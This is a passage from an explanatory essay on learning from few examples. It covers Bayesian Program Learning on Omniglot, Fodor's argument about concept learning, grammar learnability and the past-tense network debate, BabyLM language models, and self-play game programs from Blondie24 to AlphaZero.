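The 49 per cent score for new characters in a given alphabet is also less impressive than it looks. Ten of the 35 judges scored reliably below chance and eight above it, which means many could tell the drawings apart but disagreed about which were the machine's. In a control test, Lake and colleagues paired BPL's characters with the wrong alphabets, and judges again scored 49 per cent. The original test therefore shows that BPL could invent believable characters, but not that it could match an alphabet's style. Among judges who said they had looked at style, some expected the computer to stay closer to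 the examples and others expected people to.

### Omniglot since 2015

The 2015 comparison is now out of date, as neural networks soon improved at one-shot recognition. But according to *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), many researchers had made the task easier. Some asked networks to tell apart characters from different alphabets, which look less alike. They also rotated the background characters by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotation as a new character, giving the networks four times as many to learn from.

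To see how much this helped, Lake and colleagues retested one successful type of network. Its error rate was 4.0 per cent on the easier task, 13.7 per cent on the original one, and about 30 per cent with only five background alphabets. The best network in their review had an error rate of 1.5 per cent within an alphabet, using rotated and distorted characters. Under the original conditions, the best error rate was still 7.3 per cent. No new system had attempted all five tasks: recognizing a character, drawing new examples, working out the strokes, and inventing characters with or without an alphabet to follow.

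Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, wrote that networks were by then close to optimal on one-shot recognition. They thought that the networks' long preliminary training and BPL's built-in knowledge both went against the idea of learning from one example. Their own system used no background alphabets. It describes the ink in one image as a few overlapping blobs and compares characters by how well their blobs match. Judges could not reliably tell its drawings from people's, but it chose wrongly 29 per cent of the time when picking among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Zou and Kurtz do not claim that the system is a blank slate, and they chose the number of blobs by testing the system on other characters.

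Researchers still use Omniglot, though often for other purposes. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) uses its characters to study when a network relies on examples in its input and when it relies on information stored in its weights. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), researchers first trained a network on an artificial task with random data. They then kept its inner layers fixed and trained only new input and output layers, and the network could still learn to classify Omniglot characters from examples. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026) uses Omniglot to measure how similar different scripts are.

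These experiments do not test all five original tasks, so they do not show how well the large models of 2026 would do on all five. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because Omniglot has been public for more than a decade and training data drawn from much of the internet may include the test characters.

### What BPL was given and what it learned

People supplied the idea that characters consist of strokes and strokes consist of movements. They also supplied the four ways of placing a stroke, the model of ink, the search procedure and the recorded pen movements. Lake and colleagues say that the causal part of the model, its account of how a pen produces a character, was "prewired".

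BPL built its library of 1,250 movements by grouping about 55,000 recorded ones from the background alphabets. It also learned which movements tend to follow each other, that people usually start near the top left, and how much drawings of the same character differ. It estimated that half of all strokes begin along an earlier stroke. It then learned a program for a character from a single image, without anyone having described the character to it.

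"One example" therefore leaves out a lot of earlier experience. The 30 background alphabets contain more than 19,000 drawings, each with a record of how somebody drew it. The adults in the experiment had spent years reading, writing and drawing. The comparison is fairer with five background alphabets, and BPL's error rate hardly changed. BPL needed little data largely because much of its knowledge was already in the model.

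BPL could use one program for several tasks, which Samuel's checkers program and Thompson's circuit could not do, but those tasks all involved drawn characters. Arriaga (2024) points out in *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning* that the original method does not apply directly to solid objects under realistic lighting. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of such models, describes a general trade-off in which a specialized language for writing concepts makes the search for them more efficient but the learner more rigid, while people learn very different kinds of concepts from few examples.

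### Does the hypothesis space already contain every concept?

A critic could say that neither model learned a new concept, because each model's hypothesis space already contained every concept it could infer. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made a general version of this argument in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. He held that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what falls under it and checking that hypothesis against experience. But to form the hypothesis "the program accepts powers of two", a learner must already be able to represent powers of two. The learner can therefore use experience to find out which concept fits, but not to gain a concept it had no way to represent.

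The objection works well against the number game. Tenenbaum put "powers of two" on the list of hypotheses himself, and the examples only selected it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, so choosing one of them takes 100 bits if all are equally likely. Choosing one of the 5,083 hypotheses on the list takes about 12 bits, so by this measure the list supplied about 88 of the 100 bits before the first example.

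BPL has parts and rules for combining them rather than a list of characters, and it assembles a program only when it needs one for an image. Psychologists have long studied concepts that people build this way, such as "large and red and round" (Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008). Two strokes of two movements each allow 1,250⁴, or about 2.4 trillion, sequences, before shapes and positions vary. Saying that BPL already had all of these characters repeats Marks's mistake about evolutionary search, which was to count everything a system allows as something already put into it.

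Fodor's defenders can correctly answer that the rules still fix what the learner can represent and that learning never extends this range. But being able to represent a concept is different from having it ready to use. BPL can recognize a new character and draw another example of it on request only after it has been given an example. If this does not count as acquiring a concept, it is hard to see what a person acquires by learning a new letter.

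Fodor's argument was about people, and he accepted that a great many of their concepts must be innate. Critics thought this implausible for concepts such as "carburettor", and some took it as a sign that the argument was wrong. If the argument shows that BPL learned no new concepts, it shows the same about anyone who learns by forming and testing hypotheses.

Other replies deny that all concept learning works like that. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children can acquire concepts they could not previously express. For example, many children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what the words mean. They learn the first few meanings one at a time, and later realize that each word means one more than the word before it. In her view, the memorized list gives them a structure that they gradually fill with meaning. Defenders of Fodor reply that a child who can notice the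 pattern must already be able to represent "one more".

BPL's library of movements raises the same difficulty. The model learned its 1,250 movements from data, but it describes each one as a curve with five control points, so it could represent all of them before it saw any drawings. Lake and colleagues suggest that a deeper model might learn the causal structure they built in, but that model would still need a hypothesis space. Researchers can also make the space much larger, for instance by writing the hypotheses in ordinary language, as *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) does for the number game.

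The argument is most useful for identifying what a particular system cannot learn. BPL can draw a symmetrical character, but it has no way to represent symmetry itself. If every character in a new alphabet were symmetrical, a person would probably notice and invent more symmetrical ones. BPL could copy strokes from the examples, but it could not learn the rule unless somebody first added symmetry to the language used for its programs.

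## Learning grammar from examples

BPL could learn a letter from one drawing, but rules of grammar are harder to show. Adults rarely state them, many could not if asked, and the sentences a child hears may fit several rules equally well. In his *poverty-of-the-stimulus* argument, the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children still arrive at the right rules, so they must be born knowing something about what grammars are like. If he is right, a system without such knowledge should fail to learn grammar from the amount of language a child hears.

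### The yes/no question

The best-known example concerns questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", and two rules would produce that change:

- Move the first auxiliary verb ("is", "can" and so on) to the front.
- Move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" The first rule looks simpler because it needs only the order of the words. The second requires a speaker to treat "the dog that is barking" as one unit with a smaller clause inside it. Linguists call this nesting *hierarchical phrase structure*.

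Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) set out the argument in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*. Children of three to five form such questions correctly and do not seem to make the mistake that the first rule predicts. Yet they seldom hear the sentences that would decide between the rules. From recordings of adults talking to two children, Legate and Yang estimated that such sentences make up between 0.045 and 0.068 per cent of the total, or about one in 1,500 to 2,200. If that is too few to learn from, and the right rule is no simpler than the wrong one, something else must be guiding the children.

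Perfors and colleagues point out that concluding this guidance is innate requires the further premise that children could not have learned the guiding knowledge before they learned the rule. That knowledge might also not be specific to language. Both sides can agree that children have an inductive bias, since every learner needs one, but they disagree about whether it is a bias about grammar.

Other critics dispute the claim that children don't make this mistake. In one experiment, six- and seven-year-olds sometimes produced questions such as "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" Reali and Christiansen argued that a child could avoid the mistake without knowing about phrases. They counted which words follow which in speech to children, and used the counts to classify questions as right or wrong. The method was correct 96 per cent of the time. The wrong question about the dog, for example,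 contains the pair "that barking", which is unusual in English whatever the structure of the sentence. Other researchers have criticized this result, but it is a reason to be cautious about any test in which a learner only has to tell a good sentence from a bad one, because the learner might pass by using word pairs alone.

Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) give a mathematical reply, outlining a proof that a learner can recover the exact system behind a wide class of languages purely from samples. But the proof shows only that such learning is possible in principle, so whether a child can learn this way also depends on how much language the child hears.

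### A network learns the past tense

Some psychologists questioned whether children learn rules at all. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland compared language to a honeycomb, whose cells are regular because balls of wax press against each other. A rule can describe the pattern, but the wax contains no statement of it. They tried to show that the English past tense could arise in a similar way, without a stated rule.

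Children learn the past tense in three rough stages. At first they use only a few past forms, mostly common irregular ones such as "went" and "came", and usually get them right. Later they know many more verbs and start to say "goed" or "wented". They also add the ending to invented verbs, saying "ricked" if they have learned "rick" as a word for an action. Eventually the correct irregular forms return. Psychologists had taken the middle stage as strong evidence that the child had found a rule.

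Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each input was connected to each output, which makes 211,600 connections, and every connection had a weight that started at zero. For each output unit, the network added up the weights from the active inputs, much as the spam filter did with its features. It then turned the unit on with probability

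p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sum − threshold)/T))

where T sets how random the response is. With T at 15 and a threshold of 0, a sum of +45 turns the unit on about 95 per cent of the time, and a sum of −45 about 5 per cent.

During training, a program compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was wrong, the program corrected its weights in steps of 1, as the spam filter's procedure did, and moved its threshold by 1 in the opposite direction.

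### Why the network made a child's mistakes

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the three stages with a smaller network of eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern turned on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The regular output kept the first two units and switched the third from 7 to 8 or from 8 to 7, so 2-4-7 became 2-4-8. They made one of the 18 patterns, 1-4-7, an exception that stayed the same.

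| Training so far | Response to the exception |
|---|---|
| 20 rounds with the exception and one regular pattern | Each unit right nearly 90% of the time |
| 10 rounds with all 18 patterns | The regular answer, which is wrong |
| 40 rounds with all 18 | Still wrong on units 7 and 8 more than half the time |
| 500 rounds with all 18 | Right nearly all the time |

With only two patterns to learn, nothing in the training marks either as the exception. Once the other 16 are added, 17 of the 18 patterns push the shared weights towards swapping 7 and 8, and the network loses the answer it had learned for the exception. It relearns that answer only after it has almost stopped making mistakes on the regular patterns, because until then their corrections outweigh those from the exception.

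The full simulation had a similar schedule:

| | Irregular verbs | Regular verbs | Share regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 rounds | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Next 190 rounds | 84 | 336 | 80% |
| Used only for testing | 14 | 72 | 84% |

The network did well on the eight common irregular verbs for the first 10 rounds. From about the 11th round to the 30th, regularized forms such as "goed" were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

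The network also matched children in some finer details. Early on, forms like "goed" were clearly stronger than forms like "wented", but they were about equal after 100 rounds. Psychologists had found a similar shift as children get older. The network also tended to leave verbs alone if they already ended in "t" or "d", as preschool children do, presumably because verbs like "hit" and "cut" already look like past tenses. It mastered the kinds of irregular verb in roughly the same order as children, though two kinds were out of place.

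Rumelhart and McClelland measured the errors by comparing how well each answer on a short list accounted for the network's active output units. For "give", the list was "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". The network was therefore limited to the listed answers, which included the mistakes that children make.

### How much the training list and the sound code supplied

In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince listed eight faults in the model. They rejected its explanation of why children go through a stage of saying "goed". The model began making such errors when Rumelhart and McClelland enlarged its list from 10 verbs to 420, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent. Pinker and Prince argued that this change caused the errors, and that children's vocabularies show no such jump when their errors begin.

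Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but noted that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. Faster growth alone, however, would not have the same effect. The small network did worse on the exception because nearly all the new patterns followed one rule. If the proportions of regular and irregular verbs stayed steady, the network might still make errors, but this explanation for their sudden appearance would no longer hold.

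The coding of sounds was another large contribution from people. Rumelhart and McClelland described a word by its overlapping groups of three sounds, with a marker for each end. "Came" has three groups:

(start, k, ay), (k, ay, m), (ay, m, end)

Each group turned on 16 of the 460 units, each of which stood for a combination of features, such as "a vowel between two consonants made by stopping the air". The program also turned on most of the similar units, so that what it learned about one sound would carry over to others. This code determined which verbs the program treated as alike. It also suited the task, because the sound of the regular ending depends on the verb's last sound: it is "t" in "walked", "d" in "jogged" and a syllable in "sweated".

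The code did not record the order or number of the groups, and Pinker and Prince criticized the model for being unable to represent some words. The invented words "tata" and "tatata", for example, contain exactly the same four groups of sounds, so the network could not distinguish them. Pinker and Prince also objected that the model could learn rules that no human language has, such as saying every verb backwards. Nothing in particular about a network of this kind would make that rule harder to learn than adding "-ed".

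The criticisms were partly about one network design, which later researchers changed. They added a layer of units between input and output, which lets a network respond to combinations of features, and they tried training lists with different mixtures of verbs. Supporters of rules built their own learning programs, and one that looked for symbolic rules formed the past tenses of unseen verbs far better than the networks it was compared with. Researchers on the other side then showed that those networks were unusually poor, and a different network did better than the rule-finding program.

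The dispute gradually shifted to how people form the past tense. Pinker came to favour an account in which memory stores the irregular forms and a rule supplies the regular ones. McClelland and Patterson say in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that this account predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it whatever a verb sounds like or means. It also predicts that brain damage can disable either the rule or the memory and leave the other intact. Network accounts predict the opposite on each point. Rumelhart and McClelland had noted in 1986 that psychologists had little detailed data on how children move from the first stage to the second, which is where a sudden change should appear.

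The network's skill came partly from its own learning and partly from how people taught it. Nobody programmed it to add "-ed", but its weights came to produce that pattern and the exceptions. However, every lesson paired a verb's stem with the correct past form, whereas a child has to notice for herself that "went" belongs with "go".

### Choosing between kinds of grammar

Perfors and colleagues took the opposite approach. They accepted that people know structured rules, and asked whether a learner could infer from ordinary speech that sentences are made of nested phrases. Their learner used Bayes's rule to compare grammars of four kinds:

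- A *flat* grammar is a list of every sentence pattern heard so far.
- A *one-state* grammar lets any kind of word follow any other.
- A *regular* grammar builds a sentence from one end to the other, and each rule says what may come next.
- A *context-free* grammar defines phrases, which can contain other phrases and appear in different places.

Only the last kind has hierarchical phrase structure. Every kind began with the same prior probability, P(T). For a kind of grammar T, a particular grammar G and the data D,

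P(G, T | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G | T) × P(T)

The middle factor favors simpler grammars, making a grammar less probable the more choices it takes to write down. The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a grammar fits the data. By the size principle from the number game, it is lower for a grammar that allows a vast number of sentences nobody says.

The data came from recordings of adults talking to a boy known as Adam, between the ages of two and five. Perfors and colleagues replaced each word with its category, so "Eagles can fly" became "noun, auxiliary, verb". The 21,671 sentences they kept reduced to 2,336 different patterns. The scores below are logarithms of probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better:

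| Best hand-written grammar of each kind | Number of rules | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Regular | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Context-free | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The list fits best but is far too complicated, and the one-state grammar is simple but fits badly. The other two differ by only 101 on this logarithmic scale, but that makes the context-free grammar about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The gap grew to 311 after a computer search improved the hand-written grammars.

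The context-free grammar does better than the regular grammar because it is more compact. Adults use phrases like "the dog in the garden" both before and after the verb. A regular grammar needs separate rules for the two positions, because a verb has to follow the phrase in the first position, while the sentence can end after it in the second. A context-free grammar needs only one set of noun phrase rules for both positions.

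This saving doesn't help when there are few patterns to describe. The list scored best for the eight most common patterns, the one-state grammar for 37 or 67, and the context-free grammar for 268 or more. When Perfors and colleagues divided the recordings by age instead, an hour of conversation from when Adam was two years and three months old was enough for the context-free grammar to score best.

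They then tested the grammars on Chomsky's example. Adam's recordings included "Eagles that are alive can fly" but no question of the form "Can eagles that are alive fly?" The context-free grammars accepted the question anyway and rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?" The regular grammars rejected both. The recordings did contain simple questions and noun phrases with clauses inside them, and a grammar that treats a noun phrase as a unit can put such a noun phrase into a simple question. So the evidence for a rule need not include an example of it. Counting how rarely children hear the deciding sentences misses this indirect evidence, which is a serious problem for the original argument.

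### What the Bayesian learner was given

People wrote the winning grammars. Perfors and colleagues ran a wide automatic search only for regular grammars, and reasoned that a better context-free grammar would only strengthen their result. That reasoning is sound, but the result shows only that a learner who already had the candidate grammars could choose well among them. It leaves open whether a child could find those candidates among all possible grammars. By the measure used for the number game, choosing between four equally likely kinds of grammar takes only two bits of information.

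Perfors and colleagues also supplied the word categories, and left out about 16 per cent of the sentences because they were ungrammatical or had complicated structures. They argue that the complicated ones would have favoured phrases even more. They are more cautious about the categories, and say that the best regular grammar might use quite different ones. They do not claim that a two-year-old could draw the conclusion after an hour, since the child would first have to sort words into categories and follow fairly complex sentences.

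The scores above count each sentence pattern once, and that choice mattered a great deal. When Perfors and colleagues counted all 21,671 sentences separately, the regular grammars won easily, at −135,704 against −145,729 for the best context-free one. Counting repeats gave more weight to how well a grammar fit the sentences, but no more weight to its simplicity. They argued that people often repeat stock phrases such as "How's it going?" from memory, so a learner should not treat every repetition as new evidence about grammar. A model with such a memory did favour a context-free grammar again, by −133,659 to −133,958, though those figures came from only a partial search. The result therefore depends on a reasonable assumption about memory that the researchers had to add.

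Chomsky's supporters can also say that the study addresses a different issue, because its grammars accept or reject sentences and do not describe a question as a rearranged statement. Berwick and Chomsky objected that the grammars fail to capture the whole English system of auxiliaries. The learner could also represent phrases from the start, as Fodor would have insisted. Perfors and colleagues concede both points. They claim that a learner able to represent both kinds of pattern does not need a built-in preference for phrases in language, and the results support this.

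### Language models on a limited number of words

A language model learns by predicting words, without being given a list of grammars or word categories, and any grammar it acquires is stored in its weights. Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to see how much such models can learn from limited text. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) limited the two main tracks to 10 million and 100 million words of text inspired by what children hear. One aim is to find training methods that need less data. The other, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), is to make models more like people, so that the results of experiments on models are more likely to apply to people.

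The limits are looser than they sound. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that a model may go through its text ten times, with no limit on computation, so in the larger track it can process a billion words. Much of the text is also unlike what a toddler hears. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) classes 39 per cent of the first round's data as developmentally plausible. Since the second round, entrants have been able to assemble their own text within the same limits, as announced by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*.

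The main test of grammar, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in as little as one word. A typical pair might be:

- The dogs that chased the cat are hungry.
- The dogs that chased the cat is hungry.

A next-word model gives each sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each predicted from the words before it:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

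A model gets a pair of sentences right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Take the pair "The dogs that chased the cat are hungry" and "The dogs that chased the cat is hungry". Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.02 and "is" 0.005, and gives "hungry" the same probability after either verb. The first sentence is then four times as probable, so the model gets the pair right. Guessing would score 50 per cent. This pair is a good test because a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cat", would choose "is". A badly designed pair can let a model succeed using word counts alone, as Reali and Christiansen's method did with questions.

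Later rounds test more than grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tests for 2026, some of which measure how closely a model's behaviour resembles that of people. One compares the probability a model gives each word with how long people take to read it. Another checks whether a model learns words during training in the same order as children do.

In 2025 the organizers ranked entrants separately for language tasks and for likeness to people. Among systems trained on 10 million words, the winner on language tasks was a *masked* language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Its designers let the choice of hidden words change during training. Other strong entries combined this exercise with ordinary next-word prediction. So part of the progress has come from people finding better exercises, just as Samuel improved his program's corrections between series of games. *Data-Efficient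 Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the fourth round, in 2026, added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. It also notes that the challenge does not require entrants to simulate a whole child.

It would be hard to conclude from these tests that a model had caught up with a child. A five-year-old has heard well under 100 million words, has heard most sentences only once, and can both form questions and recognize grammatical ones. BLiMP tests only recognition. A model might choose the right sentence in nearly every pair after learning its words in an order no child follows, so the separate ranking for human likeness is useful.

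### Putting a prior into a network

Bayesian models generalize from few examples but are usually too restrictive for natural text, while neural networks can handle natural text but need far more examples than people get. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to combine the strengths of both by transferring a Bayesian model's inductive bias into a neural network before training it on English.

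They used a method called model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network to be good at learning. It goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a small artificial language from the Bayesian model's prior.
2. Copy the network's starting weights and train the copy on a few examples of that language.
3. Test the copy on other examples, and adjust the original starting weights so that the copy would have done better.
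4. Repeat with a great many languages.

In symbols, if w is the set of starting weights and ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, each round computes

w′ = w − a∇L_examples(w)

w_new = w − b∇L_test(w′)

where a and b are small numbers that set the size of each step. The first line is ordinary learning. The second changes the point from which learning starts. Simple languages have a high prior probability, so they turn up often, and the starting weights come to suit them.

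The resulting network could learn artificial languages from a few examples, as a Bayesian model can. It could also learn parts of English grammar from ordinary text, and did better than a standard network on recursion (when a phrase contains another of its own kind) and priming (when a recently used construction becomes more likely to be used again).

Researchers dispute whether the network really contains a prior. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, say that the method only gives the network favourable starting weights. Later training rewards fit alone, without weighing it against a prior, so nothing stops the network from drifting towards complicated solutions. They report that the network overfits, learning accidental features of its examples, and that it generalizes poorly to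 new data where a true Bayesian learner would not.

Even if they are right, the experiment changes the argument about innateness by showing that a bias that helps with grammar can be a set of numbers that nobody can read as a statement about language, rather than rules or a list of permitted grammars. The bias still came from people, because somebody wrote the prior used to generate the artificial languages. For a child, natural selection would have to supply the bias.

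### What a child hears and what a large model reads

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely between families, but a few million words a year is typical. At that rate, a child reaches the larger BabyLM limit of 100 million words at about the start of adolescence, if at all. The largest language models are trained on far more. Companies seldom publish figures for their newest models, but Meta reported training Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text that average a little less than a word. That is very roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit, and a child who heard 100 million words every twelve years would need more than a million years to hear as many.

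The ratio exaggerates how badly the models learn grammar. A large model's training text also teaches it dozens of languages, programming and many facts, and learning to form English questions alone would not take trillions of words. The BabyLM models are a fairer comparison, because they learn one language from an amount of text that a person could plausibly encounter. However, written text helps a model in ways that speech does not, because it is already divided into words and sentences and much of it has been edited.

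A child gets information that text leaves out. Speech has rhythm and tone, which often mark where a phrase ends. The people who talk to a child look at things, point to them and hand them over, so the child can often guess what a sentence means before she understands its grammar. She can also try out a sentence, such as a request for a biscuit, and see whether it works.

Researchers do not know which of these differences matter most. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot be essential. Models do not seem to be held back by lacking the simplified speech that adults use with small children, either. *BabyBabelLM* cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on such speech did not consistently improve a model's grammar. In another experiment, with German, complex constructions helped models learn syntax, while fragments helped them learn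 words. Some BabyLM rounds have included a track that adds material other than text, and one in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger language model. In the interaction track, the text used to train the larger model has to be counted too.

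## Board games learned by self-play

A program that learns a board game through self-play produces its own examples, whereas a language model needs text that others have produced. Researchers can therefore test how well the program learns without human knowledge of the game. Samuel's checkers program relied on 38 terms he had written for judging positions. In the sixty years after his 1959 paper, researchers removed the expert terms, then the records of human games, and eventually the rules a program uses to look ahead.

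### Checkers without a list of terms

*Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, by Chellapilla and Fogel, describes a program from around 2000 that had no such list. It became famous as Blondie24, after a name it used online. Like Samuel's program, it chose moves by minimax, but a neural network scored the positions and an evolutionary search set the network's weights.

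The network received 32 numbers, one for each square that a piece can occupy. An empty square was 0, the program's ordinary pieces were 1 and its opponent's were −1. The program's kings were K and its opponent's were −K. Samuel had fixed a king's value at one and a half ordinary pieces, but here K began at 2 and could evolve to any value between 1 and 3.

Chellapilla and Fogel still gave the network two kinds of help. A list of 32 numbers does not show which squares are close together, so they gave the network a first layer of 91 units, each connected to one square block of the board. The blocks ranged from 3 × 3 up to the whole board. They also fed the sum of the 32 numbers, which is the difference in pieces, straight to the network's output, but did not specify whether a larger difference was good or bad.

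The search began with 15 random networks. Each produced one offspring by changing all 5,046 of its weights, without crossover. Every weight w had its own step size σ, which also changed:

σ_new = σ × e^(0.084r)

w_new = w + σ_new × s

Here r and s are random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Offspring inherited their step sizes, so selection also affected the size of later mutations.

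All 30 networks then played five games each as red against randomly chosen opponents from the same population, searching four ply ahead. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2. The 15 networks with the highest totals became the next parents. The procedure included no step for working out which moves had won a game, the problem that had occupied Samuel. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had doubted that the result of a whole game contained enough information for learning.

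The system had little information to learn from. Picking the best 15 of 30 candidates in each generation conveys at most 27.2 bits, so the 840 generations could convey at most about 22,900 bits, or 4.5 for each weight. The run took six months and about 126,000 games.

Chellapilla and Fogel then played 165 games on a gaming website, using the best network to choose their moves. They did not tell their opponents, and only two mentioned a suspicion that they were facing a computer. The site used the *Elo* system, common in chess, in which a player's expected score depends on the gap between the two ratings:

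expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score 10 points out of 11. The network's average rating was 2046, higher than that of 99.61 per cent of the site's rated players.

| Opponent's rating | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 84 | 20 | 11 |
| 2000–2099 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 2100–2199 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
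| 2200 and above | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The network Blondie24 had a rating of 2046, which is in the expert class, one below master, and it lost all six of its games against players rated as masters. The survey *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) nonetheless credits it with master level.

A program that searches eight ply ahead and only counts pieces will also beat many people, so Chellapilla and Fogel matched the network against one. When both searched to the same depth, the network won 10 games, lost 1 and drew 3, though another program had to finish most of them. When both had the same thinking time, the piece-counting program usually searched at least two ply deeper, and the network still won 8, lost 2 and drew 4. The second result could be luck (p = 0.11), but the first is hard to explain unless the network had acquired some knowledge of position. Chellapilla and Fogel could not identify that knowledge.

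They compare the network's task to playing a game without knowing its object and getting only a total score after several games. But they supplied more than this comparison suggests, because the look-ahead gave every won position the highest possible score and every lost one the lowest, so even a random network would play toward a win within four ply.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Counting stones is a poor way to tell who is winning. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that nobody wrote successful rules of thumb for it, and programs therefore had to learn to judge positions.

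DeepMind, a company owned by Google, first trained its Go program AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Writing about its successor, AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a long-standing ambition to achieve superhuman performance "with no human input".

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learned. A neural network takes a position and gives two outputs. The first, p, is a probability for each possible move. The second, v, is an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start at random, so both outputs are worthless to begin with. Training repeats the following steps:

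1. The program plays itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using p to choose which moves to explore and v to judge the positions it reaches.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one, and stores the position with each move's share of the tries, π.
3. At the end of the game, the program labels every stored position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
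4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and uses the new weights in later games.

The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a standard method in Go programs. It runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches one it has not evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line. At each point, the simulation follows the move with the highest

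Q + c × P/(1 + N)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor c is the same for every move in the position. With invented numbers and c = 3:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

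The network gave A the highest probability, but B has led to better positions, so the next simulation tries B. Move C has a fairly large bonus because the search has not tried it yet. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Suppose 200 of them try A, 1,300 try B and 100 try C. The shares π are then 0.125, 0.8125 and 0.0625, and training will raise the probability the network gives B in positions like this one.

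The program measures the network's error on each position as

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is smallest when p equals π. In the example it falls from 1.19 to 0.60 if the network learns to match the search exactly.

The method works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Samuel had also relied on this, but AlphaGo Zero did not need a fixed term like his piece advantage because it trained v to predict the winner of each game.

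After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm together with human games and features, and had won 60 online games in a row against the strongest professionals.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. So AlphaGo Zero had learned to play differently from humans.

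AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including common corner sequences, and later preferred some variations that professionals had not used. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. But it understood "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the board, only much later in training, whereas people learn them early.

### One method for three games

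AlphaGo Zero still had some help specific to Go. A rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original, so DeepMind turned each training position into eight. This would be wrong for chess, where pawns move in only one direction. For AlphaZero, DeepMind stopped using the symmetries, allowed for draws, and used the same network design and nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own).

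Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report these matches against leading programs:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155, lost 6, drew 839 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
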